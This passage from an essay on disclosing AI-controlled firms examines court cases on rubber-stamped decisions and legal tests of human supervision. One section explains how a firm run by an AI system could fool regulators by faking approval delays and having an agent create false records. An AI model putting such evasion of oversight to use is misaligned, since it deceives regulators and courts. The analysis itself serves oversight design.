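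Even without the timings, the number of denials would have shown how little time each claim could have received. The director who signed van Terheyden's letter rejected 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. If she had worked 40 eight-hour days and done nothing else, she would have had nine and a half seconds for each. The count came from a monthly scorecard that Cigna kept to track how quickly its directors cleared cases. The scorecard is good evidence about whether doctors were thinking, partly because Cigna didn't design it to prove that.

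Cigna disputes this account. In a public statement, it describes PxDx as simple code matching without algorithms or AI, and says that it automatically pays 94 per cent of the claims that go through the process and that medical directors review the mismatches. In its answer to a patients' lawsuit in California, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether certain services are medically necessary. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said that directors considered the procedure, the diagnosis code and the coverage policy before approving a denial. It is hard to see how anyone could consider all three in 1.2 seconds, so Cigna's description of the review is doubtful if the figure is right.

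The patients' insurance plans promised that a medical director would determine medical necessity. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors were the ones using PxDx. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that reading of the plans in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), holding that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicts with their plain language. The court had to assume at that stage that the patients' allegations were true, so it has not found that the directors only pushed a button.

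Patients could not reliably tell how Cigna had handled their claims. Six sued over PxDx, but a Cigna medical officer swore that every PxDx denial generates a separate letter listing the billed services, the diagnosis codes and the coverage policy, and that no such letters existed for three of the six. Those three had no evidence to the contrary, and the court dismissed their claims about PxDx. The letter identifies claims that went through PxDx, but it can't show whether a director considered the mismatch or just clicked, since Cigna would send the same letter either way.

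Finding out what the directors did has been slow and expensive. According to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026), by August 2026 Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, several of its witnesses had testified, and deadlines for further motions ran into 2027.

PxDx is only a partial analogy for Firm R. People at Cigna wrote the list of acceptable diagnoses, much as an owner might set a refund limit and let software apply it. If people have settled a rule carefully, a reviewer may have little left to consider in each case, so a fast approval proves less. But a rule can miss something about a particular patient. Van Terheyden appealed, and another Cigna doctor upheld the denial on the ground that he had no previously documented deficiency. The test was meant to find out whether he had one. An outside reviewer then judged the test medically necessary, and Cigna paid. The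 company had estimated that only 5 per cent of people would appeal a PxDx denial, so few of the approvals would face that kind of check.

### The foreclosure affidavits

The documents that American mortgage companies submitted to courts to repossess homes are a more direct test of the third premise than Cigna's letters, because they included an account of how the decision was reached. An employee typically swore to have personal knowledge of the loan. In 2010, according to the Congressional Oversight Panel's *November Oversight Report* (2010), employees or contractors of Bank of America, GMAC Mortgage and other large loan servicers testified that they had signed thousands of documents claiming knowledge they didn't have, and that they had backdated some of them. The press called the practice "robo-signing".

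One of the signers was Jeffrey Stephan, who led a team at GMAC that prepared documents. In August 2009 he signed an affidavit in support of foreclosing on Nicolle Bradbury's house in Maine. In it, he stated that he had custody and control of the loan records. The trial court relied partly on this affidavit when it ruled that Bradbury was liable on the loan and that only the amount remained to be settled.

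Bradbury's lawyer then got permission to question Stephan under oath. In the *Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan* (2010), Stephan recognised his signature but had no memory of signing the affidavit. His staff printed the documents, filled in the blanks and stamped the names, and his part in a foreclosure was to sign. As Maine's highest court recounted in *Federal National Mortgage Ass'n v. Bradbury* (2011), he also testified that he didn't read the affidavits, look at their exhibits or sign in front of a notary. He checked only the calculation of the amount owed. The trial court withdrew its ruling on liability, found that the affidavit had been submitted in bad faith, and ordered the lender, Fannie Mae, to pay Bradbury $23,779.36 for the legal costs of exposing it.

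The affidavit had not changed between the two rulings. Levy, a judge who dissented because he wanted the trial court to consider harsher sanctions, observed that a careless or dishonest signer can easily produce an affidavit that looks trustworthy "within its four corners". He also noted Stephan's testimony that he signed about 8,000 documents a month. In a month of 21 eight-hour workdays, that allows about 75 seconds per document, even if he did no other work.

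A second human signature hadn't helped. A notary, whose role was to guard against false affidavits, had falsely certified that Stephan appeared in person and swore to this one. A disclosure law that responded to Firm R by requiring a second director's signature could fail for the same reason.

For written accounts, the third premise was already true before AI could draft them. GMAC needed a team of 15 to mass-produce false descriptions of a careful process. An AI system would produce them more cheaply and probably make them more convincing by adding details specific to each loan. The premise fails for testimony. Stephan readily signed a false description of his work, but he didn't stand by it when a lawyer asked him about his daily work.

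However, testimony exposes nothing until someone has a reason to ask for it. A Florida court had sanctioned GMAC for the same practices in 2006, and Stephan had testified in cases in Florida and New Jersey before Bradbury's lawyer questioned him. Fannie Mae also tried and failed to keep the Maine deposition from becoming public.

### When people did the work credited to AI

Some companies have made the opposite false claim, crediting an AI system with work that people did. Presto Automation sold a system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found in a January 2025 order that Presto had claimed its product eliminated human order-taking, when the vast majority of orders needed human help. Presto's securities filings had revealed in late 2023 that off-site workers, in places such as the Philippines, were helping with more than 70 per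 cent of orders. By then the SEC was already investigating the company's claims about its AI.

The shopping app Nate promised to complete online purchases automatically. In April 2025, federal prosecutors charged its founder with fraud. They allege that he raised more than $40 million on claims about its AI while its automation rate was effectively zero, and that hundreds of contractors in the Philippines completed the purchases by hand. The Information had reported on the manual work in 2022.

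Presto poses a problem for the argument, because a filing eventually revealed how the work was done. But Presto had sold shares to the public and was under investigation, and the 70 per cent figure had to come from records of who had handled the orders. Presto's original public claims would have looked the same if the technology had worked.

Both companies were also hiding something easier to find than what Firm R hides. Hundreds of workers need wages, managers, instructions and computer accounts, and any worker can talk to a journalist. Firm R would be hiding a lack of attention, which requires no money or extra staff, so its payroll would list one chief executive, as Firm H's does.

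### Whether an interview would do better

A regulator who distrusted written accounts could summon the chief executive and ask about the warehouse, but research by the psychologists Kevin Corti and Alex Gillespie suggests that this would work less well than one might hope. In *A Truly Human Interface* (2015), they had people, whom they call "echoborgs", repeat aloud in real time the words a chatbot supplied. Other participants either talked face to face with an echoborg or read the chatbot's words on a screen.

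When participants knew they were taking a Turing test, the human speaker made the chatbot seem more human-like but no more likely to pass as a person. In another experiment, participants had to judge whether their partner was producing a chatbot's words or only pretending to be a chatbot, and those who met a human speaker were more likely to think it was pretence. In a third, participants didn't know a chatbot was involved. The vast majority of those who met a human speaker sensed nothing robotic about the conversation, unlike those who used the screen.

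An unsuspecting interviewer would therefore probably credit R's chief executive with any sensible answers that came through an earpiece. The Turing test result is more encouraging, since it suggests that people who are looking for a chatbot can still detect one when a human speaks its words. But the chatbots of 2015 were often detectable because they gave irrelevant replies, whereas a current system could discuss the warehouse better than most executives. A suspicious interviewer today would have to remove devices and keep the questions secret beforehand, rather than rely on the answers.

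Even then, the answers would mostly show what the chief executive knows on the day of the interview. R's chief executive could study the file the night before and describe the purchase fluently, while H's chief executive, who did evaluate it, might have forgotten the details. Stephan couldn't remember signing an affidavit ten months earlier, but an honest reviewer with a heavy workload might not have either. His most damaging answers were about his routine. Questions about habits, such as which documents the chief executive opens and whom they call, are harder to prepare for because the interviewer can check the answers against colleagues' accounts and computer logs. They are also more relevant to supervision, which depends on how a person ordinarily treats proposals.

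### Staging the evidence

Approval times were informative in the calculation partly because none of the invented firms knew that anyone would check them. Once a regulator announces that it will, Firm R can program its system to hold every approval for eight minutes. Suppose that such delays reduce the share of AI-directed firms with median approvals under ten seconds from 70 to 20 per cent, while supervised firms change nothing. A fast median would then raise the probability of AI direction from 20 to only 33 per cent. If the share fell to 10 per cent, the same as among supervised firms, the measure would be worthless. If it fell to 5 per cent, a fast median would count slightly in a firm's favour, because firms hiding AI direction would take the most care to slow their approvals.

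The usual answer is that staging supervision takes effort and leaves evidence. A delay on the approval button is easy to add, but the approval time has to agree with other records. The document log should show the analysis open for those eight minutes, and no record should show the chief executive giving a speech at the time. Some of these records belong to airlines, phone companies and estate agents, so the firm can't rewrite them. R also has to guess which records an investigator will compare.

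Staging approvals can create evidence more incriminating than what it conceals. A supervised firm would have almost no reason to send a message asking for a fake delay on approvals. If investigators would find such a message in 5 per cent of AI-directed firms and 0.1 per cent of supervised ones, the likelihood ratio is 50. Finding one would raise the probability of AI direction from 20 to about 93 per cent, while finding none would lower it only to 19 per cent. Such a message can decide a lawsuit against one firm, but searching for them is a poor way to screen thousands.

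AI also makes staging easier. An agent could email an estate agent with sensible questions about the roof, and the estate agent would then hold a genuine record of an enquiry that no person made. The exposures at Cigna and GMAC relied on employees or former employees, and a firm consisting of one director and an AI system has none. The company that supplies the AI system may keep logs that R can't alter, which could make it the best remaining source of evidence. The cases of Cigna, GMAC, Presto and Nate are known because their secrets came out, so they show that records and testimony can expose an empty signature or a false claim about AI, but not how often they do.

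R's chief executive cannot stage everything without effort, because human time is the hardest thing to fake, especially if the investigator can compare records from several places. An executive who has to be at the desk with the analysis open for eight minutes has little reason not to read it, though nothing forces them to.

### How far the argument holds

The first two premises mostly hold for today's filings, so the argument mostly succeeds for those filings. Adding a box for a written explanation wouldn't change this much, because firms with something to hide could write explanations as plausible as any other firm's.

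The third premise fails for internal records taken together. R's system can write any single document as easily as H can, but it can't as easily make a year of logs, messages, calendars and other people's recollections agree. This difference will shrink as AI systems get better at producing consistent records and as firms employ fewer people who could contradict the records.

The conclusion that *no* filing could separate the firms is therefore too strong. A law could require companies to file figures drawn from their internal records, such as the median time between opening a proposal and approving it. At first, that figure might separate many firms like H from many like R. But each company would calculate the figure itself and know in advance that it mattered, so the filing would stay informative only if an outsider could check it against the original logs.

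## Legal tests of whether a signatory really decided

Courts have compared company paperwork with other evidence for more than a century, because a tax bill or a person's liability can depend on whether the director who signed a decision actually made it. They usually suspected that a parent company, a dominant shareholder or an adviser had made it instead. The same question now arises about software under data-protection law.

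### Where a company's decisions are made

Britain can tax a company formed abroad as a resident if its "central management and control" is in Britain. The test comes from the House of Lords case *De Beers v Howe* (1906), which Lord Justice Newey summarised in the Court of Appeal's *HMRC v Development Securities plc & others* (2020). De Beers had its head office in South Africa, and held its general meetings and mined and sold its diamonds there. But most of its directors lived in England, and the board, meeting in London, settled the contracts with diamond buyers, the development of the mines and the use of the profits. The House of Lords held that the company was resident in England. Lord Loreburn called residence a pure question of fact that depends on how the company actually does business, not on its internal rules.

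Under this test, a company is resident where its high-level decisions are made, so a court must identify who made them. In *Unit Construction v Bullock* (1960), the boards of three Kenyan subsidiaries let their parent company's board run them from London. The subsidiaries' constitutions gave the London board no authority to do this. The House of Lords nevertheless held that the subsidiaries were resident in Britain, because the test concerns actual management, or what economists call real authority, even when it is irregular.

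The case is harder when the local directors do act, but only on somebody else's plan. Ron and Gail Wood wanted to sell a chain of greetings card shops, and the accountants Price Waterhouse designed a scheme to reduce their tax using a Dutch company, Eulalia. Eulalia's only director was a trust company owned by the bank ABN AMRO. Within a week of its appointment, the trust company agreed that Eulalia would buy just under half of the business for £23.7 million, under a contract drafted by Price Waterhouse. Eulalia sold the shares three months later for £30.8 million. The tax authority claimed that Eulalia was resident in Britain and assessed the Woods for about £12.3 million.

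The tax commissioners who first heard the case found no sign that the trust company had considered how the price was set. They held that "going through the motions" of signing did not amount to management. The High Court reversed their decision, and the Court of Appeal upheld the reversal in *Wood & Anor v Inspector of Taxes* (2006), usually known as *Wood v Holden*. Lord Justice Chadwick distinguished an outsider who proposes, advises on or influences a decision from one who dictates it. There was no evidence that anyone had dictated this one, so the trust company, having signed, "must, in fact, have decided to do so". He added that an ill-informed decision is still a decision. Sir Christopher Staughton stressed that the trust company had the right and the power to refuse.

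This test is easy to meet because it requires the power to refuse but very little understanding, and a court applying it presumes from a signature that the signer decided. Mr Justice Park, the High Court judge, recognised an exception for directors who sign documents "mindlessly, without even thinking what the documents are". Firm R's chief executive fits that exception, but someone would have to prove it, because a court that saw only the signed resolution would probably conclude that the chief executive had decided.

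### How much a director has to know

In *Laerstate BV v Revenue & Customs* (2009), the First-tier Tribunal described a more detailed test, a scale that runs from signing blindly to making an informed decision.

| What the director does | Has the director decided? | A warehouse purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Signs at the signature page, whatever the document contains | No | Approving the message unopened |
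| Knows what the document is, but signs without considering whether to, and lacks the minimum information anyone would need to choose | No | Knowing that the firm is buying a warehouse, with no idea whether the price is sensible |
| Considers whether to sign, with that minimum but less than a reasonable director would want | Yes, though badly | Reading the AI system's summary of the price and approving it on that basis |
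| Has enough information for an informed decision | Yes | Comparing the price with recent sales and asking whether the firm needs the space |

Firm R's chief executive is at the bottom of this scale and Firm H's is at the top. Many executives who use AI will be in between, where the result depends on what counts as minimum information. The tribunal's example was knowing whether the price was sensible, or having had advice on it. An AI system can put a sentence about the price into every proposal, so an executive who reads for a minute before signing might count as having decided. The example doesn't settle whether the advice may come from whoever is proposing the deal, as it usually does with an AI system.

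The tribunal also considered whether directors must have been ready to refuse a bad proposal, which is part of supervision as defined here. An earlier tax case had required that the directors would have refused an improper or unwise transaction. The judges thought this unnecessary, because directors who exercise their discretion with enough information have made a decision even if they would also have approved a worse proposal. But they accepted that when a director goes along with a shareholder's inadvisable proposal, this is evidence that the shareholder made the decision. Tax law therefore treats readiness to refuse as relevant evidence rather than a requirement, which makes it easier to prove that directors decided than that they supervised.

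Dieter Bock, a German investor, owned Laerstate, a Dutch company with a large stake in the conglomerate Lonrho. He resigned as a director in August 1996, leaving Johannes Trapman as Laerstate's only director. That autumn Trapman signed the notices that obliged the mining company Anglo American to buy the Lonrho shares for £258 million. Bock testified that he had left the matter entirely to Trapman.

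The tribunal disbelieved this, mainly because of a letter and the timing of the sale. Bock had written to Anglo's chief executive about a telephone call in which he said he would be "putting you on formal notice to put my shares to you". Trapman's notice of intention to sell went out at about the time of that call. Trapman could have completed the sale from 9 October but waited until 29 October, while Bock tried to negotiate a different arrangement. The judges reasoned that an experienced businessman making his own decision would not have delayed receiving £258 million for 20 days without a reason, and neither man offered one. They concluded that Trapman had signed when Bock told him to.

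Trapman's signatures and the company's resolutions were genuine, and were misleading only about whose plans they followed. The tribunal discovered this by comparing their timing with someone else's negotiations. An investigator could do something similar at Firm R by checking whether the chief executive's approvals ever depart from the AI system's schedule for the chief executive's own reasons.

### Directors who carry out instructions

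Australia uses the same test of residence and has applied it more strictly. In the High Court of Australia's *Bywater Investments Limited v Commissioner of Taxation* (2016), four companies had made profits on the Australian stock exchange. One claimed to be run from Samoa. The other three, including Bywater Investments, claimed to be run from Switzerland by a director named Peter Borgas, who they said had signed every document by which they did business.

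Borgas also testified that he made all the commercial judgements for one of the companies, which produced many documents to support him. The trial judge, Perram, rejected the testimony as untruthful and found that the documents were contrived. A deed between Vanda Gould, a Sydney man, and a nominee company helped prove that Gould owned and ran the companies. The directors in Samoa knew nothing about the businesses whose money they took in and lent out, so they couldn't have judged the risk of a loan.

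The companies' lawyers made two arguments that a firm like R might use. They argued that a test based on directors' states of mind would cause "a lamentable degree of uncertainty" and much litigation. They also argued that the Samoan company's transactions were so simple and so obviously in its interest that the directors didn't need to think about them. Firm R's chief executive could say the same about the decisions of a system that is nearly always right. The High Court of Australia dismissed the appeals. Four of its judges held that a board gives up control if it acts as a "puppet or cypher" and merely records and implements an outsider's decisions. They also said courts should not follow *Wood v Holden* if it meant that such a board still had control.

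The directors in the 2020 case, which involved the British group Development Securities, were neither dishonest nor careless. In 2004 the group set up three companies in Jersey to buy assets from it for more than they were worth, so that it could claim larger tax losses. The companies were to pay about £20.1 million for one property with a market value of about £7 million. The scheme worked only if the companies were resident in Jersey when they exercised their options to buy.

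The Jersey directors' first board meeting lasted from about 11 until 4, with a break for lunch. They took legal advice in Britain and Jersey, and read the option agreement closely enough to spot a discrepancy in the notice period. After a ten-day trial, the tribunal of first instance found that they had checked whether the purchases were lawful but had never considered whether to make them. The directors had believed the parent company was instructing them to buy.

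The typed minutes recorded that the directors had approved the options "after consideration", but the tribunal thought this wording too formulaic to prove much. It gave more weight to the handwritten notes of Anne Hembry, the administrator who attended the meetings. Her notes referred repeatedly to an instruction from the parent and recorded no discussion of the merits. The directors agreed that she took accurate notes, so the tribunal concluded that no such discussion had taken place. A record of the time they spent would have been misleading, because they spent hours on the papers without considering the merits.

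A higher tribunal overturned this decision and the Court of Appeal restored it, but the appeal judges did not agree about what it means to decide. Lord Justice Nugee accepted the result only because of how the parties had argued the appeal. He thought the instruction explained why the directors had decided to buy, but did not show that they hadn't decided. Lord Justice David Richards thought that if the directors were acting on an instruction, the parent had inevitably made the decision. Lord Justice Newey declined to express a view on Nugee's doubts.

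An executive who checks only that the AI system's proposals are lawful would resemble the Jersey directors. But the directors believed their parent company had told them what to do, whereas an AI system normally has no authority to give a chief executive orders. A court that followed Chadwick or Nugee would probably treat the system's output as advice and the approval as a decision. The Australian judges would be more likely to ask whether the executive had actually considered the company's interests.

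Firm H would pass under any of these approaches. Firm R would fail if the evidence about the unopened message came out, but it is unclear what would follow. In each case where the courts found that the directors had not decided, they identified other people who had, and those people lived somewhere. Behind R's chief executive there is only software, which has no residence. A court might then say that the chief executive made one high-level decision, to follow the system, and remained in control by being free to reverse it. That would produce a sensible tax bill, but would also classify R as a company with human management. (The question is hypothetical for American federal tax, which treats a corporation formed in Delaware as American wherever its directors are.)

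### Control from behind the board

British company law looks past the signature for a different reason, which is to stop people from running companies while avoiding a director's liabilities. vLex's *Holding company directors* explains that a shadow director is a person whose directions or instructions the actual directors are accustomed to following. The Companies Act 2006 exempts someone whose advice the directors follow only because that person gives it in a professional capacity. Without this exemption, a solicitor could become a shadow director of every client company whose directors regularly follow the solicitor's advice.

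In *Secretary of State v Deverell* (2000), a case about disqualifying people from running companies, the Court of Appeal interpreted "shadow director" broadly. A shadow director must have real influence over the company's affairs, but the board need not have surrendered its judgement, and advice can count as a direction if the board habitually acts on it. TaxationWeb's *Company residence central management and control* asked whether *Wood v Holden* had implicitly overturned *Deverell*. The two seem compatible, because an adviser can have enough influence to deserve liability while the directors still make the decisions.

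Courts in these cases examine the outsider's pattern of conduct and the capacity in which the outsider acted. In *Smithton v Naggar* (2014), a director of a holding company was closely involved with one of its subsidiaries. The Court of Appeal held that he was neither a shadow director nor a de facto director of the subsidiary. Much of what he did was consistent with his roles at the holding company and as a client, so his involvement did not prove that he was directing the board.

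If a human consultant had sent Firm R all the recommendations that its AI system sends, R's chief executive would clearly be accustomed to acting on them, and the consultant might be a shadow director unless the professional exception applied. The AI system can't be a shadow director because the definition requires a person. The system's supplier is a legal person, but supplying software that generates instructions about R's warehouses probably doesn't count as giving those instructions. Neither H nor R would have a shadow director.

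Britain's control register applies some of this law to company filings. Most companies must investigate who their "people with significant control" are and report them to Companies House, the national registry, but companies listed on the main British markets are exempt. The register covers large shareholders, people who can appoint most of the board, and anyone else who exercises "significant influence or control". The UK government's *Statutory guidance on the meaning of “significant influence or control” over companies* (2026) explains that phrase.

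One passage comes close to a disclosure rule based on agreement rates. A person exercises significant influence or control if their recommendations are "always or almost always followed" by the shareholders who hold most of the votes. The example is a founder who has sold most of their shares but still tells the other shareholders how to vote. The rule predates the 2026 text, which replaced a 2017 version according to HSF Kramer's *Updated statutory guidance on the PSC regime*. Norton Rose Fulbright's *The new PSC regime for companies* described the same rule when the register was introduced.

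The passage applies only to recommendations about shareholder votes, so it would not cover advice to a chief executive about a warehouse. It also doesn't define what percentage counts as "almost always", over what period, or whether a vote on a merger counts for more than one on reappointing the auditor. The founder is reportable even if the shareholders study each recommendation before voting and find it sound.

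The UK government's standard for boards is looser. It covers an outsider who regularly directs or influences a significant section of the board, or whom the board regularly consults and whose views influence its decisions. If a legislature extended this standard to AI systems, both H and R would have to report theirs, because H's chief executive also consults the system and often follows it. The wording about shareholders would separate the two companies better, since H has rejected several proposals in a year and R has rejected none. But it would also cover a careful executive whose system had made no bad proposals.

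The exceptions would exclude most AI systems anyway. Professional advisers and suppliers don't count for those roles alone, unless the role differs materially from the usual one or is one of several ways in which they influence the company. Being a sole director doesn't count on its own either. If the chief executives of H and R own their companies, a British-style register would list both as owners and show no difference between them.

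The equivalent American rule comes from the Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed in 2021 to expose the owners of shell companies. It requires companies to report individuals who own at least a quarter of the company or exercise "substantial control" over it. Senior officers automatically count as having substantial control. So does anyone who can appoint or remove them or most of the board, and anyone who directs or has substantial influence over important decisions, such as major spending and the choice of business lines. R's chief executive would therefore be reported as a senior officer even if they made no decisions.

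Very few companies now have to report their owners and controllers. In March 2025 the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network issued an interim rule that exempted every company formed in the United States, which includes H and R because they are Delaware corporations. Only companies formed abroad that register to do business in a state still have to report, and they can leave out owners or controllers who are American. Even if H and R had to file, the form would not have helped much, because it has spaces for an individual's name, birth date, address and identity document, and an AI system has none of these.

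### Decisions based solely on automated processing

Under data-protection law, the test is whether a human took part in the decision, so there is no need to find a person behind the board. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. Mozzarelli and Schneider (2026), in *AI and Strategic Decisions*, report that the Court of Justice of the European Union has interpreted this right as an outright prohibition, although the regulation has exceptions.

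That interpretation comes from the court's 2023 judgment about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a low SCHUFA score, and SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores while the bank made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused loans when the score was low. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Under SCHUFA's reading, the agency could avoid the rule because it didn't make the decision, and the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

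This reasoning locates the decision in the software's recommendation rather than in the signature. It would not apply to the warehouse decision, which is not about an individual. If H and R both used their AI systems to recommend which employees to dismiss, R's recommendations would very probably count as the decisions, because its chief executive approves every one unread. H's position is less certain, because a careful employer can also draw strongly on a recommendation. The court's phrase concerns how much the output influences the result, which is not quite the same as whether a person considered the decision.

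Dutch courts have looked more closely at the human's contribution. Several drivers sued Uber in Amsterdam after it closed their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber replied that its software only flagged suspicious behaviour and that employees in a specialist risk team made the decisions. The district court accepted this in 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected it in 2023 because Uber had not shown that the employees' part was much more than symbolic. For example, Uber had not established the employees' qualifications and knowledge, and nobody had talked to the drivers before the decision. In a parallel case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, the district court found that a system docked drivers' pay for invalid trips without any human involvement.

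The result in the Uber case depended on who had to prove what. Uber knew how its staff worked and the drivers did not, so the appeal court counted the missing evidence against Uber. The same approach to the dismissals would favour H if its chief executive could describe the review and back this up with notes or messages. An equally careful executive with no records might lose. R would have to invent a review, and an employee's lawyer could test the story.

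Legislators try to define the human's part in advance in newer laws. Under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling, the automated assessment of a person's characteristics. The Act doesn't otherwise define "meaningful", but ministers can make regulations on what counts. H's review counts as meaningful involvement and R's click doesn't, while regulators and courts are left to decide the cases in between.

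California's privacy regulations are more specific. They took effect in January 2026, although businesses have until January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions. That part covers technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in matters such as lending, housing and employment. It does not apply if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the system's output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

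These requirements closely match the understanding and the power to refuse in the definition of supervision. Firm H's chief executive meets them, but Firm R's doesn't because there was no analysis. California doesn't require evidence that the reviewer *would* reject a bad recommendation. A tired reviewer who reads every file and always agrees could satisfy the wording, unless a regulator argued that reading with no prospect of disagreeing isn't analysis.

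The EU's AI Act also regulates system design. Article 14 requires the makers of "high-risk" systems to enable people to interpret and override the output, stop the system, and stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it. Mozzarelli and Schneider object that this treats the human as an outside monitor of a product and neglects how the person and the system reach a decision together. They also point out that the high-risk list omits many business uses of AI. A system that chooses warehouses or merger partners would generally fall outside it, so the law on human involvement is most developed for decisions about individuals and least developed for a company's own strategy.

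### Judging after the event

These tests work only after the event, once someone with legal powers has forced the evidence to be disclosed. They are also slow. Laerstate's transactions took place between 1992 and 1996, and the tribunal heard the case in 2009, when Trapman was too ill to testify. The Jersey purchases of 2004 reached the Court of Appeal in 2020. In *Wood v Holden*, ABN AMRO's witness could no longer remember the events, and the commissioners said they would have been sceptical if he had claimed to remember them.

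Supporters of disclosure can reply that the cases show courts can apply the distinction between H and R. Judges have repeatedly distinguished directors who decided from directors who only signed, even when the signatures were genuine and, in *Bywater*, when someone had manufactured the supporting documents. If a future form asked whether a human supervised the company's main decisions, a court could therefore test the answer.

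The reply defeats the objection that supervision is too subjective for law. But most of the tax cases depended on evidence left by a second human. Bock wrote letters, Gould signed a deed, and an administrator wrote down a parent company's wishes by hand. At Firm R there is no second human, so an investigator would have to prove that the chief executive contributed nothing without being able to identify another person who made the decision. The investigator might have to rely on the AI supplier's logs instead.

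The courts have also been able to choose a legal test after hearing the facts, whereas a chief executive completing an annual form would have to apply one alone and beforehand. The answer would be easy for H and R, but an executive who reads the summary, checks that the purchase is lawful and approves it would face much the same question on which Nugee and Richards disagreed after a ten-day trial and two appeals.

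## Where the category of AI-controlled firm would begin

Even an honest chief executive with perfect records might not know how to answer a form that asked whether the company was "AI-controlled". The legal tests apply to one decision at a time, such as a share sale or a dismissal, but a company makes thousands of decisions a year. An AI system might make some of them alone, draft others and have no part in the rest. If a firm counts as AI-controlled when its important decisions are AI-directed, the definition must still specify which decisions are important and how many of them must be AI-directed.

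### The vagueness argument

One argument concludes that there is no such category to disclose:

1. A firm that uses no AI is not AI-controlled.
2. A long series of firms could lead from that one to a firm with no humans, each only slightly more automated than the one before.
3. No step that small can turn a firm that is not AI-controlled into one that is.
4. So no boundary separates the two kinds of firm, and a law about AI-controlled firms has nothing to refer to.

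A firm could realistically move to AI control in small steps. *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company* (Gil, 2026), published before Skyfall AI bought its online businesses, reported a plan for the company's AI to oversee pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations while gradually reducing human involvement. Under such a plan, there may be no single day when the AI takes over.

The argument is a version of the sorites paradox, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* traces to the Greek philosopher Eubulides. One grain of wheat isn't a heap, and adding one grain never turns a non-heap into a heap, so a million grains aren't a heap either. Taken literally, the premises about firms lead to the equally odd conclusion that a firm with no humans isn't AI-controlled. The same small steps in reverse would prove that a firm with no AI is AI-controlled.

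Most philosophers of vagueness think this reasoning contains a mistake, though they disagree about where. Defenders of the epistemic theory hold that some exact number of grains makes a heap and that nobody can discover it. Supervaluationists hold that "heap" has many acceptable precise meanings, each with an exact boundary in a different place. Neither theory supports concluding that a category is empty because its edge is blurred. Supervaluationism also suggests that a legislature could choose one acceptable meaning and write it into law.

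### Two scales of automation

Engineers have divided the range between human and machine control into steps since long before AI agents. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how people could operate underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. Their report included a ten-level scale, which later writers usually quote in a shortened form:

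| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves |
| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if it decides to |
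| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the human |

A legislature could start the category at level 6, where the AI acts unless a person vetoes the decision, rather than waiting for approval as it does at level 5. But a chief executive could still supervise a warehouse purchase if they had a week to veto it, though not if they had only one second.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels, each named for the user's role. An *operator* (L1) directs the work and gets the agent's help on request. A *collaborator* (L2) shares the planning and can take over any of the agent's tasks. A *consultant* (L3) gives preferences and expertise to an agent that leads the work. An *approver* (L4) hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants a consequential action signed off. An *observer* (L5) can read the logs and press an emergency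 off-switch, but can't otherwise change what the agent does. In the warehouse example, an L3 agent would ask the chief executive what the firm needed from a building, an L4 agent would choose a building and ask for confirmation, and an L5 agent would choose and buy one without asking.

Other scales use the same words differently. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces one in which the "consultant" is the AI system at level 2, whereas Feng and colleagues use that name for the human at level 3. A statute that relied on a level number would have to specify which scale it meant.

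Neither scale separates Firm H from Firm R. In both firms the system carries out its suggestion once the chief executive approves, which is level 5 on the older scale and L4 on the newer one. Feng and colleagues list how to avoid "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open questions about L4. They also observe that an L4 agent that needs only a simple approval to earn money poses much the same risk as an L5 agent that needs none.

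The vagueness argument relies on a sorites series, which has to run along a dimension that settles whether the word applies, as the number of hairs does for "bald". The argument is weak here because the amount of automation doesn't settle whether an AI system controls a firm. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Ben Shneiderman objects that the ten-level scale suggests more automation must mean less human control. He treats the two as separate dimensions and wants designers to aim for high levels of both. He also describes a later refinement by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, who split automation into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A firm could automate every stage except the choice and still have a human who chooses carefully.

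The argument is easy to repair, though, by ranking chief executives by how many of 100 seriously bad proposals they would refuse. One who would refuse all 100 supervises, and R's chief executive, who would refuse none, does not. It would seem arbitrary to say that supervision ends between 61 refusals and 60. So the boundary is vague again, this time on a dimension that does matter.

### Drawing a line anyway

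Lawyers reply that a legislature can set a boundary even where no natural one exists. Britain's control register, for example, usually uses a threshold of 25 per cent of a company's shares. The nature of an owner's power doesn't change at exactly that point, but the threshold works because owners and officials can agree on who has crossed it.

Any definition of "AI-controlled" would be somewhat vague. Endicott (1997) argued in an Oxford doctoral thesis that nobody can eliminate vagueness from law, and that it makes some, but not all, legal requirements indeterminate. The definition could likewise have borderline cases and still clearly apply to Firm R.

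Choosing a threshold is harder if the legislature hasn't decided what happens to firms above it. *Line Drawing in the Dark* (2020) gives the example of jurors who must decide whether a killer's recklessness was extreme enough to make the crime murder rather than manslaughter. They can't draw that line meaningfully without more information, such as the punishment for each crime. For companies, a low threshold might be fine if the only consequence were an extra sentence in the annual report. It would be much harder to defend if firms above it lost their limited liability.

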